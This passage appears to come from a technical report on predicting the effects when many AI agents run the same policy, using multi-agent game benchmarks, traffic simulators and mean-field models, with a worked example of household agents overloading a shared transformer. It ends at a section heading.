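In Metabolic Cycles, players carry molecules to sustain two reaction cycles that produce food. Both cycles use up energy, which players replenish by bringing together by-products from the two. Leibo and colleagues attribute the collapse in scores to specialization, because some agents had learned to do one job and rely on others for the rest. If every player tends the same cycle, the other yields no by-products and the energy presumably runs out.

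OPRE's agents scored 166 and 139 when they played alongside unfamiliar agents that specialized in one cycle or the other, so they were not simply incompetent. Clean Up shows the same pattern. Its seven players eat apples, which grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a river. The group harvests little if everyone cleans and soon runs out of apples if everyone eats.

Commons Harvest is closer to the transformer example. Apples grow back more slowly as a patch thins out, and they stop growing back once no apples are left nearby. Agents trained on their own reward scored about 16 in both columns, below the 30 scored by players that moved at random. Copying made no difference because every agent had already learned to overharvest, so ordinary self-play was enough to reveal the problem. The universalization test is most useful when the trained agents differ from one another.

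A policy can therefore score low in universalization mode either because it does harm when everyone follows it, as a greedy policy does, or because it leaves other jobs undone, as a specialist's policy does. Which of these matters depends on what the designer plans to release. If a company ships one program to every customer, a collapse like OPRE's predicts what those customers would get. If it ships a planned mix of specialists, it should test that mix instead.

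### Unequal roles

A policy can also take an agent's role as an input, so that every agent runs the same code but some clean while others eat. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) added roles to the test games. Each player's role determines what that player can see and do, and researchers submit policies for each role.

For the thousand households, the designer could number the agents and use the policy "move the load if your number is 300 or lower". If every agent adopts it, exactly 300 loads move, for a gain of 300 units. But the simulation has to include how agents get their numbers. If two installers each number their own 500 households from 1 to 500, then 600 agents have a number of 300 or lower and the transformer burns out.

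Unequal roles also make averages less informative. Some households have no car to charge and can only lose from a burnout, so a policy could produce a good average while helping car owners at everyone else's expense. Leibo and colleagues suggest measuring how equally rewards are spread as well as their size. A designer can do this without extra effort by recording results for each role.

Testing a mix of agents is a poor substitute for testing full adoption. Agapiou and colleagues fill the seats in a test by drawing from the trained agents with replacement, so the same agent can occupy several seats. With seven agents and seven seats, one agent would fill every seat in only about one test in 118,000.

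### Letting everyone pursue their own goal

In their queueing study, Kwon and colleagues use simulation to model what people imagine when they universalize. Eight characters on a grid start in line for water. Each must fill a bucket and carry it to a storage area as quickly as possible. They move one square at a time, and no two can occupy the same square. In each of 39 maps, one character leaves the line and heads straight for the water.

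To simulate everyone feeling free to do this, Kwon and colleagues have each character plan the shortest path to its next goal, treating the others as obstacles that stay still. It makes a new plan after every step, since the others have in fact moved. The choice of step includes some noise:

π_i(a | s) = exp(−C_i(s, a)/T) / Σ_a′ exp(−C_i(s, a′)/T)

Here C_i(s, a) is the length of the shortest path for character i that begins with action a in situation s. A character usually takes the action that begins the shortest path, and a higher T makes it choose other actions more often. With T = 0, characters sometimes blocked each other forever. Kwon and colleagues tried six values and chose T = 0.0001, which avoided these deadlocks while keeping the paths short.

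They ran five simulations for each map and defined

Univ_M(s₀) = E[M(w)],

the average value of a measure M over the simulated histories w that begin in state s₀. Their main choice of M is the total time saved compared with everyone staying in line, divided by the time the last character in an orderly line would need. This is a universalized estimate with queueing as the baseline, scaled so that large and small maps are comparable. Five runs leave a standard error of 0.45 standard deviations, which is probably acceptable here because so little noise goes into each step.

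In this simulation, each character pursues its own goal from its own position instead of repeating the line-leaver's exact steps. If the other seven repeated those steps from their own squares, some might walk into a tree. A character already in a narrow corridor may find that following the line is quickest. Melting Pot's copies also respond to their own surroundings, but they keep whatever specialized habits the original agent learned. Kwon and colleagues' simulation is closer to the "felt free to" version of universalization, and it doesn't need the number of interested parties as an input.

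One group of 49 participants rated how acceptable the line-leaver's action was, from −50 to 50. Another group of 50 watched the same clips and rated how much better or worse off everyone would be if they all felt free to leave the line. Kwon and colleagues then predicted the first group's average rating for each map from the simulated universalizability and four measures of what the single line-leaver actually caused:

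- total time saved or lost
- places lost in the finishing order (ordinal harm)
- extra time imposed on others (cardinal harm)
- the change in the gap between the first and last to finish (inequality)

They also removed each predictor in turn and compared the fits by AIC (lower is better).

| Predictor removed | AIC | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 314.3 | 0.891 |
| Universalizability | 326.2 | 0.839 |
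| Total time saved | 322.7 | 0.854 |
| Ordinal harm | 328.1 | 0.830 |
| Cardinal harm | 316.5 | 0.877 |
| Inequality | 318.0 | 0.872 |

Universalizability clearly improves the predictions (p < 0.001), although ordinal harm improves them slightly more. In one map, water-carriers enter a narrow path two at a time, and the line-leaver sneaks in behind a pair. This saves time overall and delays the others only a little, but participants judged it wrong. In the simulation, everyone is worse off if they all do the same.

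The study fits five predictors to 39 averages, so the correlation of 0.89 would probably be lower for new maps. Measuring the simulated outcome by the extra time imposed on others, instead of the total time saved, fits almost as well (AIC 315.8), so the data don't show whether people imagine the total or the individual losses. Kwon and colleagues note that real people would predict one another's paths and steer around each other, which their characters can't do.

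Their characters move in a fixed order, starting from the front of the original line. This is a sensible way to prevent collisions, but in the transformer example the same assumption could hide a failure. Suppose the saving from moving a load is 1 unit for the first household and shrinks steadily to zero by the 250th. Agents that decide one after another, and can see how many loads have already moved, stop at 250, and the transformer survives. But if they all decide at once from last night's price, when nobody had moved, all thousand loads move and the transformer fails.

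### Agents outside the copied group

Universal adoption usually covers only some of the agents in the simulated world. Other companies' agents and ordinary people share the transformer, and the designer has to decide how they behave in the simulation. Suppose the designer supplies agents to 250 of the thousand households and considers having all 250 move their loads. Another 100 households already move theirs every night, so the baseline total is 100 units.

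| The 100 outside households | Loads in the cheapest hour | Total | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep moving their loads whatever happens | 350 | −9,650 | −9,750 |
| Follow a rule to wait once 300 loads are running | 300 | +300 | +200 |
| Learn to use the next cheapest hour, gaining 0.8 each | 250 | +330 | +230 |

Learning could also make things worse, if more households notice their neighbors' savings and join in. None of these assumptions is safe by default.

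Melting Pot keeps the outside agents' policies fixed during the test, but their actions can still change in response to other agents. In one version of Clean Up, the outside agents clean the river only if at least two others are cleaning. They stop when the others stop, whereas they would keep cleaning if their actions were replayed from a recording.

Researchers who test self-driving software face this choice too. *Driving is a Game* (2025) tests its software against all three types of traffic: cars that repeat recorded trajectories, cars that follow a simple rule for keeping their distance, and cars controlled by a model trained on human driving. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that testing against recorded traffic inflates the total number of collisions but undercounts those that the tested car causes. Recorded traffic therefore can't serve as a worst case, even though its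 cars never brake in response to the tested car.

Simple rules have the opposite problem. According to *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), Hagedorn and colleagues (2025) replaced rule-based traffic with a learned model and found that the rules had made driving software look better than it was. The scores fell by different amounts, which changed the ranking. *nuPlan-R* (2025) made a similar replacement and reports that it reveals the strengths of driving software that learns from data. A designer comparing two policies for a fleet could pick the wrong one because of how the simulated outsiders behave.

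When outsiders can adapt, past data are a weak guide to what they will do, a problem economists call the Lucas critique. *Large Population Models* (Chopra, 2025) argues that simulations can address it by modeling how people make decisions instead of projecting their past behavior. The estimate is then only as good as the model of those decisions. If the designer has little evidence about how people decide, it makes sense to run the estimate under several assumptions and to be wary of a policy that is safe under only one.

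### Errors in the simulator

More runs reduce sampling error but don't correct mistakes in the simulator. Suppose the simulator assumes the transformer can handle 300 loads, but its real limit is 270. Even after a million runs, the simulator would estimate that "move with probability one quarter" burns out the transformer on one night in 7,000, when the real rate is about one in 15. The designer should therefore vary uncertain quantities, such as the limit, within their plausible range from run to run.

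Universal adoption makes this harder because it takes the simulator far from the conditions it was built on. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) tests learned traffic models when the self-driving car behaves differently from the car in the recordings. The models caused far fewer collisions than replayed traffic, but many more than they did when the car followed the recording. The most realistic models were not always the best at reacting. For example, MTR matched recorded driving less closely than CTG but had fewer collisions when the car departed from the recording. A simulator that accurately reproduces today's traffic, which includes few AI agents, may therefore still be wrong about streets full of them.

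Researchers have simulated lines of cars running the same adaptive cruise control policy and then checked the result on the road. Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car ahead. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) drove seven 2018 car models behind a lead car and fitted a simple equation to each. In this equation, acceleration depends on the gap ahead and the difference in speed, with a short delay. The researchers then simulated lines of identical cars.

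All seven car models amplified disturbances: a small slowdown at the front grows as it passes back along the line. Gunter and colleagues tested one of them with seven identical cars behind a leader. A disturbance of 6 mph at the front grew to 25 mph, at which point the last car's cruise control switched itself off. Data from single cars were enough to correctly predict a problem that appears only when many copies follow one another. This is an easy case for simulation, though, because each car responds mainly to the one in front and a short equation describes its behavior well.

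### Cost and very large populations

A full estimate needs N × H × R decisions under the policy and the same number under the baseline. For a thousand households, a year of nights and a thousand runs, that is 365 million decisions under the policy. An ordinary computer can compute them in seconds or minutes if the policy is a simple rule. If each decision required a language model call costing a tenth of a cent, the total would be $365,000.

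Simulating interactions between agents can take more computation than simulating their decisions. The load on the transformer is just a total, so each extra household adds one number to a sum. If every agent could affect every other agent separately, a thousand agents would form about 500,000 pairs and a million agents about 500 billion. Simulators of large populations avoid this by letting agents interact only with neighbors or through shared quantities such as a price.

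Current simulators can nevertheless handle very large numbers of agents:

- *TeraAgent* (2025) presents an engine for half a trillion agents, which runs across many computers.
- Chopra reports simulating 8.4 million agents, representing the population of New York City, in 5 minutes instead of the 50 hours that a conventional simulation took.
- *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025) describes a simulator for more than 100,000 agents that runs on a single graphics processor. Each agent has its own small neural network of about 22,000 parameters.
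- *CitySim* (2025), a city simulation driven by language models, timed its framework with up to a million agents and found only a modest increase in the time per step.

These numbers are not directly comparable, because a simulation can include billions of agents only if each is much simpler than a language model. The *CitySim* test also used a standard mix of requests that mostly read data, so it is probably a poor guide to what it would take to run a million agents that reason for themselves. According to Chopra, simulations with language models as agents had included only 25 to 1,000 agents.

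Reported speeds can also fail to reflect how much hardware a simulation needs. *Population-Scalable Multi-Agent World Modeling across Scene Geometries* (2026) projects that a learned simulator would need 228 milliseconds of computing time with 1,024 agents, about twice as long as with a few agents. But the projection assumes one graphics processor per agent, excludes network communication time and goes well beyond the populations measured.

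When every agent runs the same policy, two agents with the same observation have the same probability of each action, so the program needs to compute these probabilities only once per observation. If all thousand agents see only tonight's price, the program can call the language model once per night instead of a thousand times, then draw each agent's action at random from the resulting probabilities. This reduces the bill from $365,000 to $365. The method assumes that the designer can read the probabilities directly from the model and that real instances would choose independently.

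Real agents also observe different things, such as how full their own car's battery is. Chopra handles varied populations by grouping people who make decisions in similar ways and modeling each group's behavior once. A designer could group similar observations in the same way, but would lose some accuracy near the boundaries between groups.

Simulating fewer agents is a riskier way to save money. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019) fitted a model to the cruise control of one luxury electric car. Simulated lines of these cars damped a slowdown when they were of moderate length but amplified it when they were longer. According to Gunter and colleagues, the damping could hold for up to 15 cars. An engineer who simulated only ten cars would have concluded that the system smooths traffic.

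Shrinking the population and the limit in proportion doesn't solve the problem. A designer might simulate 200 households with a limit of 60 loads instead of 1,000 households with a limit of 300. If each agent moves its load with probability one quarter, the average number of moved loads is five sixths of the limit in both cases. But random variation is relatively larger in a small group, so the simulated transformer burns out on about 4.5% of nights, roughly 300 times as often as the real one.

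## Replacing a large population with its average: mean-field models

Simulating too few agents exaggerates random variation. A mean-field model removes that variation by treating the population as infinitely large. If every agent moves its load with probability one quarter, exactly a quarter of the loads move. The designer can then track the share of agents in each state instead of each individual agent. The idea comes from statistical physics, where it simplifies the study of large numbers of identical particles.

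### Why shares are enough

Carmona and Laurière (2026), in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, use a network of computers as a running example. Each computer is either defended or undefended against hackers, and either infected or clean. A network of a thousand computers therefore has 4^1000 possible states if each computer is tracked individually.

If the computers are interchangeable, we only need to know how many are infected, not which ones. A thousand computers can be divided among four states in about 168 million ways, compared with 4^1000 if we track each computer separately. Agents are interchangeable if they all follow the same rules and affect one another only through totals or shares. The households on the transformer are interchangeable because the transformer heats up according to how many loads are running, whoever owns them.

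In a large population with independent randomness, the shares also rarely stray far from their averages. A mean-field model therefore tracks only the averages, which are four numbers that add up to 1 in the computer example. The mean field is this distribution of agents across states, together with the distribution of their actions.

### Updating the shares

Let μ_t(s) be the share of agents in state s at step t, and let π(a | s) be the probability that the common policy chooses action a in that state. The share of agents that are in state s and take action a is then μ_t(s) π(a | s). Let P(s′ | s, a, μ_t) be the probability that such an agent moves to state s′, which may depend on what the rest of the population is like. Adding up everyone who arrives in s′ gives the next distribution:

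μ_{t+1}(s′) = Σ_s Σ_a μ_t(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, μ_t)

The current distribution appears twice on the right-hand side because it determines how many agents leave each state and also influences where they go. Without that influence, a thousand agents would behave like a thousand separate copies of one agent, and testing one copy would be enough to predict the effects of universal adoption.

In the computer example, suppose all the computers start undefended and clean, every undefended computer asks for protection, and every defended one keeps it. With Carmona and Laurière's numbers and steps of 0.2 time units, a request has about a 16% chance of succeeding in each step. A clean, undefended computer has about a 3.6% chance of becoming infected in the first step. The chance rises to 3.8% in the second step because some of the other computers are now infected and can spread the infection.

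| Step | Undefended, clean | Undefended, infected | Defended, clean | Defended, infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 80.4% | 3.6% | 16.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 64.8% | 5.8% | 28.0% | 1.4% |

For the transformer, the share of agents taking an action matters more than the share in any state. Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2022), in *Mean-Field Approximation of Cooperative Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (CMARL)*, handle such cases by also calculating the distribution of actions,

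ν_t(a) = Σ_s μ_t(s) π(a | s),

and letting the transition probabilities and rewards depend on it.

### The value of universal adoption

If R(s, a, μ, ν) is the reward of an agent that takes action a in state s, the average total reward per agent over H steps is

V(π) = Σ_t Σ_s Σ_a μ_t(s) π(a | s) R(s, a, μ_t, ν_t),

with t running from 0 to H − 1. When W adds up everyone's rewards, the universalized estimate for N agents is N[V(π) − V(b)], where b is again the baseline policy. In pseudocode:

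```
function mean_field_value(π, μ, H):
    total = 0
    for t = 1 to H:
        ν = action_shares(μ, π)
        next_μ = all zeros
        for each state s and action a:
            share = μ[s] * π(a | s)
            total = total + share * R(s, a, μ, ν)
            for each state s2:
                next_μ[s2] = next_μ[s2] + share * P(s2 | s, a, μ, ν)
        μ = next_μ
    return total

estimate = N * (mean_field_value(π, μ0, H) - mean_field_value(b, μ0, H))
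```

The program draws no random numbers, so it needs to run only once for each policy.

In the computer example, each defended computer adds 0.3 to the cost per step and each infected one adds 0.5. If every computer asks for protection and keeps it, they all end up defended and about 46% are infected in the long run, at an average cost of 0.53. If none of them asks, about 44% are infected and the average cost is 0.22. Universal protection is a bad policy because the example's numbers make defended computers easier to infect, although they also recover faster. Carmona and Laurière use the example to test algorithms, so the result is not evidence about real security software.

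The transformer example is simpler. If every household's agent moves its load with probability p, the mean-field model predicts a load of 1,000p kW. The total value for one night is 1,000p if p is at most 0.3, and 1,000p − 10,000 if p is higher.

| Probability p | Predicted load (kW) | Predicted total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 | +100 |
| 0.25 | 250 | +250 |
| 0.30 | 300 | +300 |
| 0.31 | 310 | −9,690 |
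| 1.00 | 1,000 | −9,000 |

The mean-field model is exact for "always move the load", which has no randomness to ignore. It is also nearly right for a single night at p = 0.25. At p = 0.28, however, it predicts a gain of 280 units, but occasional burnouts make the true average a loss of about 470.

To extend the calculation beyond one night, the designer has to include the transformer's condition. One way is to add it to every household's state, so that all households switch from "connected to an intact transformer" to "connected to a burnt-out one" at the same moment.

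### Computing cost

Fully simulating a thousand households every night for a year, with a thousand runs, took 365 million decisions. A mean-field calculation with four states and two actions needs 32 transition terms per night, or 11,680 for the year, and would need the same number for a billion households.

The saving is also large when a language model makes the decisions. If one call per night is enough, the mean-field calculation costs 37 cents for the year, compared with $365 for a thousand simulated years.

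The amount of computation a mean-field model needs depends on the number of states, which can grow quickly. Suppose a household's state includes 100 battery levels, 20 indoor temperatures and 10 places where the car might be. That makes 20,000 states, and with two actions the update could require 800 million terms per step. Simulating a thousand individual households would then probably take less computation. A designer can also combine the two methods by simulating a sample of agents and using the share in each state to estimate μ.

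### Evaluation, control and equilibrium

Researchers use mean-field models for three tasks that are easy to confuse:

- Policy evaluation calculates what happens when everyone follows a given policy.
- Mean-field control looks for the common policy with the best result for the population.
- A mean-field game looks for an equilibrium, in which each agent does the best it can for itself given what the population does.

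Estimating what happens if every agent adopts a policy π is a form of policy evaluation. The designer has already chosen π and wants to know its consequences, regardless of whether π is a good policy or whether a selfish agent would stick to it.

In a mean-field game, one agent treats the path of μ as fixed and picks its best policy in response. The path is an equilibrium if it results when everyone adopts that policy. Mean-field control instead accounts for how changing the common policy changes μ.

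The three tasks can have very different answers. In the earlier case, the saving falls steadily from 1 unit to zero as the number of moved loads rises to 250. If it keeps falling at the same rate beyond that, it becomes a loss. The table compares this case with the original example, in which the saving is always 1.

| Task | Saving always 1 | Saving falls as more loads move |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate "always move the load" | −9,000 | −13,000 |
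| Find the best common probability | p = 0.3, total +300 | p = 0.125, total +62.5 |
| Find the equilibrium | p = 1, total −9,000 | p = 0.25, total 0 |

When the saving falls, 250 loads move at equilibrium and the transformer stays intact. A designer could reasonably conclude from the equilibrium alone that the transformer is safe if the agents respond to the price, but not if the fleet's code makes every agent move its load regardless.

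When the saving is always 1, the equilibrium is disastrous because a single agent in an infinite population has no effect on the transformer, so moving its load looks like a pure gain whatever the others do. This mostly holds for a thousand real households that randomize independently. Whatever common probability they use, the chance that exactly 300 of the other 999 loads move is at most about 2.8%. An agent that considers only its own household therefore risks an average loss of at most 0.28 units to gain 1.

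Equilibria do help count interested parties when people's interest depends on how many others act. In the example with the falling saving, n_i = 250 at equilibrium, and the designer can then evaluate that outcome like any other.

Finding an equilibrium is generally much harder than evaluating a policy. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, prove that finding one in a mean-field game that lasts only two steps can be as hard as finding one in a general game with many separate players. Researchers conjecture that no efficient general method exists for such problems.

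Evaluating a policy over a fixed number of steps avoids this difficulty, but predicting where the population eventually settles may not. Yardim and colleagues show that finding a distribution that the update leaves unchanged is equally hard in general, even for a single fixed policy. Repeating the update until the shares stop changing works in many models, but in others they may never settle. It is safer to choose a fixed number of steps and report the result over that period.

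### Current methods for finding the best common policy

A designer who has found a harmful policy will usually want a better one. Finding it is a problem of mean-field control, which Carmona and Laurière treat as a single planner's problem. The planner observes the whole distribution μ and chooses a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every individual state. The rule produces the next distribution, and the planner chooses again.

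This turns a problem with many agents into one with a single decision-maker, so standard learning methods apply. One of them is Q-learning, which estimates the long-run cost Q(μ, r) of using rule r now and the best rules afterwards:

Q(μ, r) = cost now + γ × average over possible next distributions μ′ of [lowest Q(μ′, r′) over all rules r′]

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later costs less weight. The algorithm tries out rules in a simulator and adjusts its estimates until the two sides agree.

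The simplest version stores these estimates in a table, which requires rounding μ to a grid. For the four-state computer network, Carmona and Laurière divide each share into steps of one thirtieth. That gives 5,456 possible distributions, each paired with 16 rules, for a total of about 87,000 table entries. They prove that the table's estimates converge under certain conditions, with a remaining error that depends on how fine the grid is.

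Tables quickly become too large as the number of states increases. With 11 states, the same grid would have about 848 million distributions. Carmona and Laurière therefore use neural networks for an example in which agents on a line of 11 positions must spread out to match a target distribution. Neural networks can also handle shares that don't fall on a grid, and in the computer-network example they came closer to the reference solution than the table did. Convergence guarantees for such deep-learning methods remain an open problem.

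The example with 11 positions also shows why identical agents may need to randomize. If all the agents at one position must take the same action, the population usually can't match the target. Choosing at random lets the group split, just as "move with probability one quarter" splits the households.

Another approach, the policy gradient method, adjusts the policy directly in whichever direction improves the result. In *Model-free policy gradient for discrete-time mean-field control*, Meunier and Pham (2026) present what they describe as the first such algorithm for mean-field control in discrete time. It is model-free, meaning it learns from samples and doesn't need a formula for the transition probabilities.

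An optimizer can exploit the simplifications in a mean-field model. For the transformer it picks p = 0.3, exactly at the limit, because the model contains no random variation that could push the load higher. Mondal and colleagues add a safety margin in a related problem, where they look for the policy with the highest reward that keeps a cost below a limit. They set a stricter limit in the mean-field problem than in the real one, with a margin that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and prove that the resulting policy respects the original limit in a large enough finite population.

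Their guarantee concerns the average cost over time, with later costs discounted. This suits a budget better than a transformer, which can be overloaded on a single night. For example, a policy with p = 0.3 satisfies a limit of 300 kW on the average load, but the actual load exceeds 300 kW on nearly half of all nights.

### How large the error can be

The mean-field value is exact only for an infinite population. Yardim and colleagues bound the error when N agents all follow the same policy π:

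|J_N(π) − V(π)| ≤ (A + D/2) × (c|S|/√N) × Σ_h (1 + L + L² + … + L^h),

with h running from 0 to H − 1. The symbols mean the following:

- J_N(π) is the expected total reward per agent in the real population, and V(π) is the mean-field prediction. The reward in each step lies between 0 and 1.
- N is the number of agents, |S| is the number of states and H is the number of steps.
- A measures how strongly rewards depend on the population. If two distributions are a distance d apart, an agent's reward differs by at most A × d. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the shares.
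- D is the largest difference in reward between two states when everything else is the same.
- L measures how strongly the population reacts to itself. If two distributions are a distance d apart, they are at most L × d apart after one update.
- c is √(3.1416/2), or about 1.25.

This bound applies to policy evaluation, so it is the relevant one for the universalized estimate. The main theorem by Yardim and colleagues concerns equilibria and limits how much one agent could gain by abandoning the equilibrium policy. *Shaping Large Population Agent Behaviors Through Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games* (2021) proves both kinds of result for a particular type of equilibrium, with an error that again shrinks like 1/√N.

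The 1/√N comes from ordinary sampling error. If N agents each act with probability p, the share that acts has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). With p = 0.25, this is 1.4 percentage points for a thousand agents, and quadrupling the number of agents halves it to 0.7.

The proof follows this sampling error through time. Let e_h be the expected distance between the real shares and the mean-field shares at step h. At the start, the agents' states are independent draws from μ_0, so e_0 is at most c|S|/√N. In each later step, the update multiplies the existing gap by at most L, and the agents' new random draws add at most another c|S|/√N:

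e_{h+1} ≤ L × e_h + c|S|/√N

Applying this repeatedly gives e_h ≤ (c|S|/√N)(1 + L + … + L^h). A gap of e_h in the shares changes the average reward by at most (A + D/2)e_h, and summing this over the H steps gives the bound.

The table shows the bound for two states, ten steps, A = 0.5 and D = 1. The total reward per agent is between 0 and 10, so a bound above 10 is useless.

| L | 1,000 agents | 1,000,000 agents |
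|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 161 | 5.1 |

These are worst-case limits, and the error is often much smaller. For one night with p = 0.25 and a thousand households, the bound on the distance between the real and predicted shares is 0.079, while the average distance is about 0.022. In an experiment by Mondal and colleagues, firms decide whether to invest in the quality of their products, and improving quality gets harder as the average quality rises. The gap between the mean-field value and the simulated value shrank as the number of firms grew.

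### When small differences grow

If L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps. With L = 2 and ten steps, bringing the bound below 1 requires about 26 million agents. A better proof could not remove this growth in general, because Yardim and colleagues construct a case in which the real error grows exponentially.

In one example, agents repeatedly choose between left and right, and strongly prefer the side that already has more agents. The mean-field model starts with half on each side, so neither side has an advantage and the model predicts an even split forever. In a real population, one side gets slightly more agents by chance, which attracts more agents in the next round.

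Suppose each round multiplies the imbalance by five, the growth rate in the proof. With a thousand agents, a typical starting split is 51.6% to 48.4%. It becomes roughly 58% to 42% after one round and 90% to 10% after two, and by the third round all the agents are on the same side. A population of a million starts much closer to an even split but reaches the same outcome only two rounds later.

Household agents could behave similarly if they all sought low prices. Suppose there are two cheap hours, and each agent avoids the one that was busier last night. If the agents react strongly enough, a small imbalance turns into a larger one in the opposite direction, and the crowd swings back and forth between the two hours. A mean-field model that starts with an even split would not show these swings.

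A designer can check for this problem by running the mean-field calculation again from a slightly different starting point, such as 51% to 49%. If the two paths stay close together, the shares are probably stable near that starting point. If the paths move apart, the designer should simulate individual agents.

Discounting later rewards can limit the error, but only if the discount shrinks those rewards faster than the error grows. The bound by Mondal and colleagues covers an unlimited number of steps and requires γ × S < 1, where γ is the discount factor and S is a number above 1 that increases with how strongly the agents and their environment react to the population. If S is 1.2, γ must be below 0.83, so a reward ten steps away counts for less than a sixth of an immediate one. This condition excludes many problems in which the harm takes a long time to appear.

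### What the bound assumes

The agents in a mean-field model must be interchangeable. Households with different equipment can still fit the model if the equipment is part of their state, but the approximation is less accurate for small groups. *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (2025) studies games with several populations and finds that the error depends on the size of each one. Suppose 950 households have an electric car and 50 have a heat pump, and each device runs independently with probability one half. The standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points for the share of cars charging and 7 for the share of heat pumps running. The approximation is therefore much worse for a reward that depends only on the heat pumps.

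The agents' random draws must also be independent, given their states and the common policy. If they all use the same random number, adding more agents doesn't make the average more reliable. Carmona and Laurière extend the model to shocks that affect everyone, such as the weather. The distribution μ then becomes random, so the designer has to run the update for many weather sequences and average the results. This works only for shared influences the designer knows about and includes in the model.

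Finally, rewards and transition probabilities must change smoothly with the population, so that A and L are finite. The transformer violates this condition because one extra load can destroy it. Suppose instead that the chance of a burnout rises steadily from zero at 290 loads to certainty at 310. The bound then applies, but A is about 250 in the households' units of value. For a thousand households and a single night, the bound on the error is about 20 units per household, twice what each would lose in a burnout.

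## When the average misleads: thresholds, shared randomness and networks

A designer who worries about one sharp limit can calculate the chance of crossing it directly, without a general error bound. If the thousand households randomize independently, the number of loads that move follows a binomial distribution.

### Sharp limits

Suppose every agent moves its load with probability p. The number of moved loads averages 1,000p, with a standard deviation of √(1,000p(1 − p)). Let B(p) be the probability that more than 300 loads move. A normal curve gives a good approximation:

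B(p) ≈ 1 − Φ((300.5 − 1,000p) / √(1,000p(1 − p)))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The extra half is there because loads come in whole numbers.

At p = 0.29, the average is 290 loads and the standard deviation is about 14.4. The limit is 0.73 standard deviations above the average, and a normal variable exceeds its average by at least that much 23% of the time. The mean-field model predicts exactly 290 loads and no burnouts.

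Each household gains p on average and loses 10 units if the transformer burns out, so its expected gain for one night is p − 10B(p). The table shows this gain multiplied by a thousand.

| p | Mean-field prediction | Chance of burnout | True average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +250 | 0.015% | +249 |
| 0.26 | +260 | 0.2% | +240 |
| 0.27 | +270 | 1.6% | +110 |
| 0.28 | +280 | 7.5% | −470 |
| 0.29 | +290 | 23% | −2,000 |
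| 0.30 | +300 | 48% | −4,500 |

The mean-field optimum, p = 0.30, is the worst choice in the table. The best choice is about 0.253, which leaves a margin of about three and a half standard deviations below the limit.

This margin shrinks as the population grows. With a million households and a limit of 300,000 loads, the best p is about 0.298.

A natural rule is to match the average load to the capacity. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) uses this rule as its baseline for safe behavior. When N agents share a capacity of C, each one acts with probability C/N, which is 0.30 for the transformer. In the paper's smallest case, where three agents share one unit, the rule overloads the system in 25.9% of rounds. It is therefore suitable only for systems that can withstand an overload.

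The normal approximation also works for fairly small groups. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) studies the Minority Game, in which agents choose one of two sides and those on the less crowded side win. Some agents run a stronger language model and the rest run a weaker one. In an infinite population where the stronger agents all follow one rule, their advantage flips from a gain to an equal loss at one exact share of adopters. In a finite population of N agents, the change is gradual, over a range whose width shrinks like 1/√N. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the approximation came within about 0.1 of the exact advantage for 11 agents and within 0.03 for 101.

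### Shared randomness

All of this assumes that each agent makes its own random draw. If all thousand copies share one draw, perhaps because the developer gave them the same random seed, they all move their loads or none do. With p = 0.25, the average is still 250 loads moved a night, but the expected value for one night falls from +249 to −2,250. The transformer has a 94% chance of burning out within ten nights.

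A random influence that reaches every agent, such as a shared seed, the weather or a message they all read, is usually called common noise. Let Z be the common noise and p(Z) the probability that an agent moves its load given Z. Once Z is known, the remaining randomness is independent across agents, so in a large population the share of loads moved is close to p(Z) rather than to the average of p(Z) over all values of Z.

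The averaging argument therefore holds, but only conditional on the shared randomness, or common noise. Carmona and Laurière note that the typical error in an average is still proportional to 1/√N when measured from the conditional average. *Quantitative propagation of chaos for mean field Markov decision process* (2022) extends the idea to whole decision problems, showing that the N-agent problem approaches a mean-field problem with common noise.

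In practice, the designer has to apply the threshold before averaging over Z. Suppose agents move their loads with probability 0.1 on mild nights and 0.4 on cold ones, and half the nights are cold. The average probability is 0.25, which looks safe. But about 400 loads move on a cold night and burn out the transformer, so the true expected value is the average of +100 and −9,600, or −4,750. The general formula is

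expected total = Σ_z P(z) × [1,000p(z) − 10,000B(p(z))],

where P(z) is the probability that the common noise takes the value z.

If the designer can't list every shared influence, a single number can stand in for them. Let ρ be the correlation between two agents' choices. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, split the variance of an average into a part that shrinks as N grows and a floor that doesn't. For the share of loads that move, this gives

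variance = p(1 − p) × [(1 − ρ)/N + ρ].

In the next table, p stays at 0.25 and only the correlation changes. The calculations use a beta distribution for p(Z), a common choice for a probability that varies.

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of moved loads | Chance of burnout | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 0.015% | +249 |
| 0.001 | 19 | 0.6% | +190 |
| 0.01 | 45 | 13.5% | −1,100 |
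| 0.2 | 194 | 34% | −3,200 |
| 1 | 433 | 25% | −2,250 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be almost undetectable in a test of two agents, but it raises the chance of a burnout from one night in 7,000 to about one night in seven. Adding households would not help, because with ρ = 0.01 the share of moved loads varies as much in even an infinite population as it would among 100 independent households.

A designer can measure ρ by simulating many nights, running, say, 100 copies on each with the shared inputs they would get in reality. If the copies act independently, the share that moves each night should have a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points. Any variation beyond that comes from the shared inputs.

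### How alike copies of one model behave

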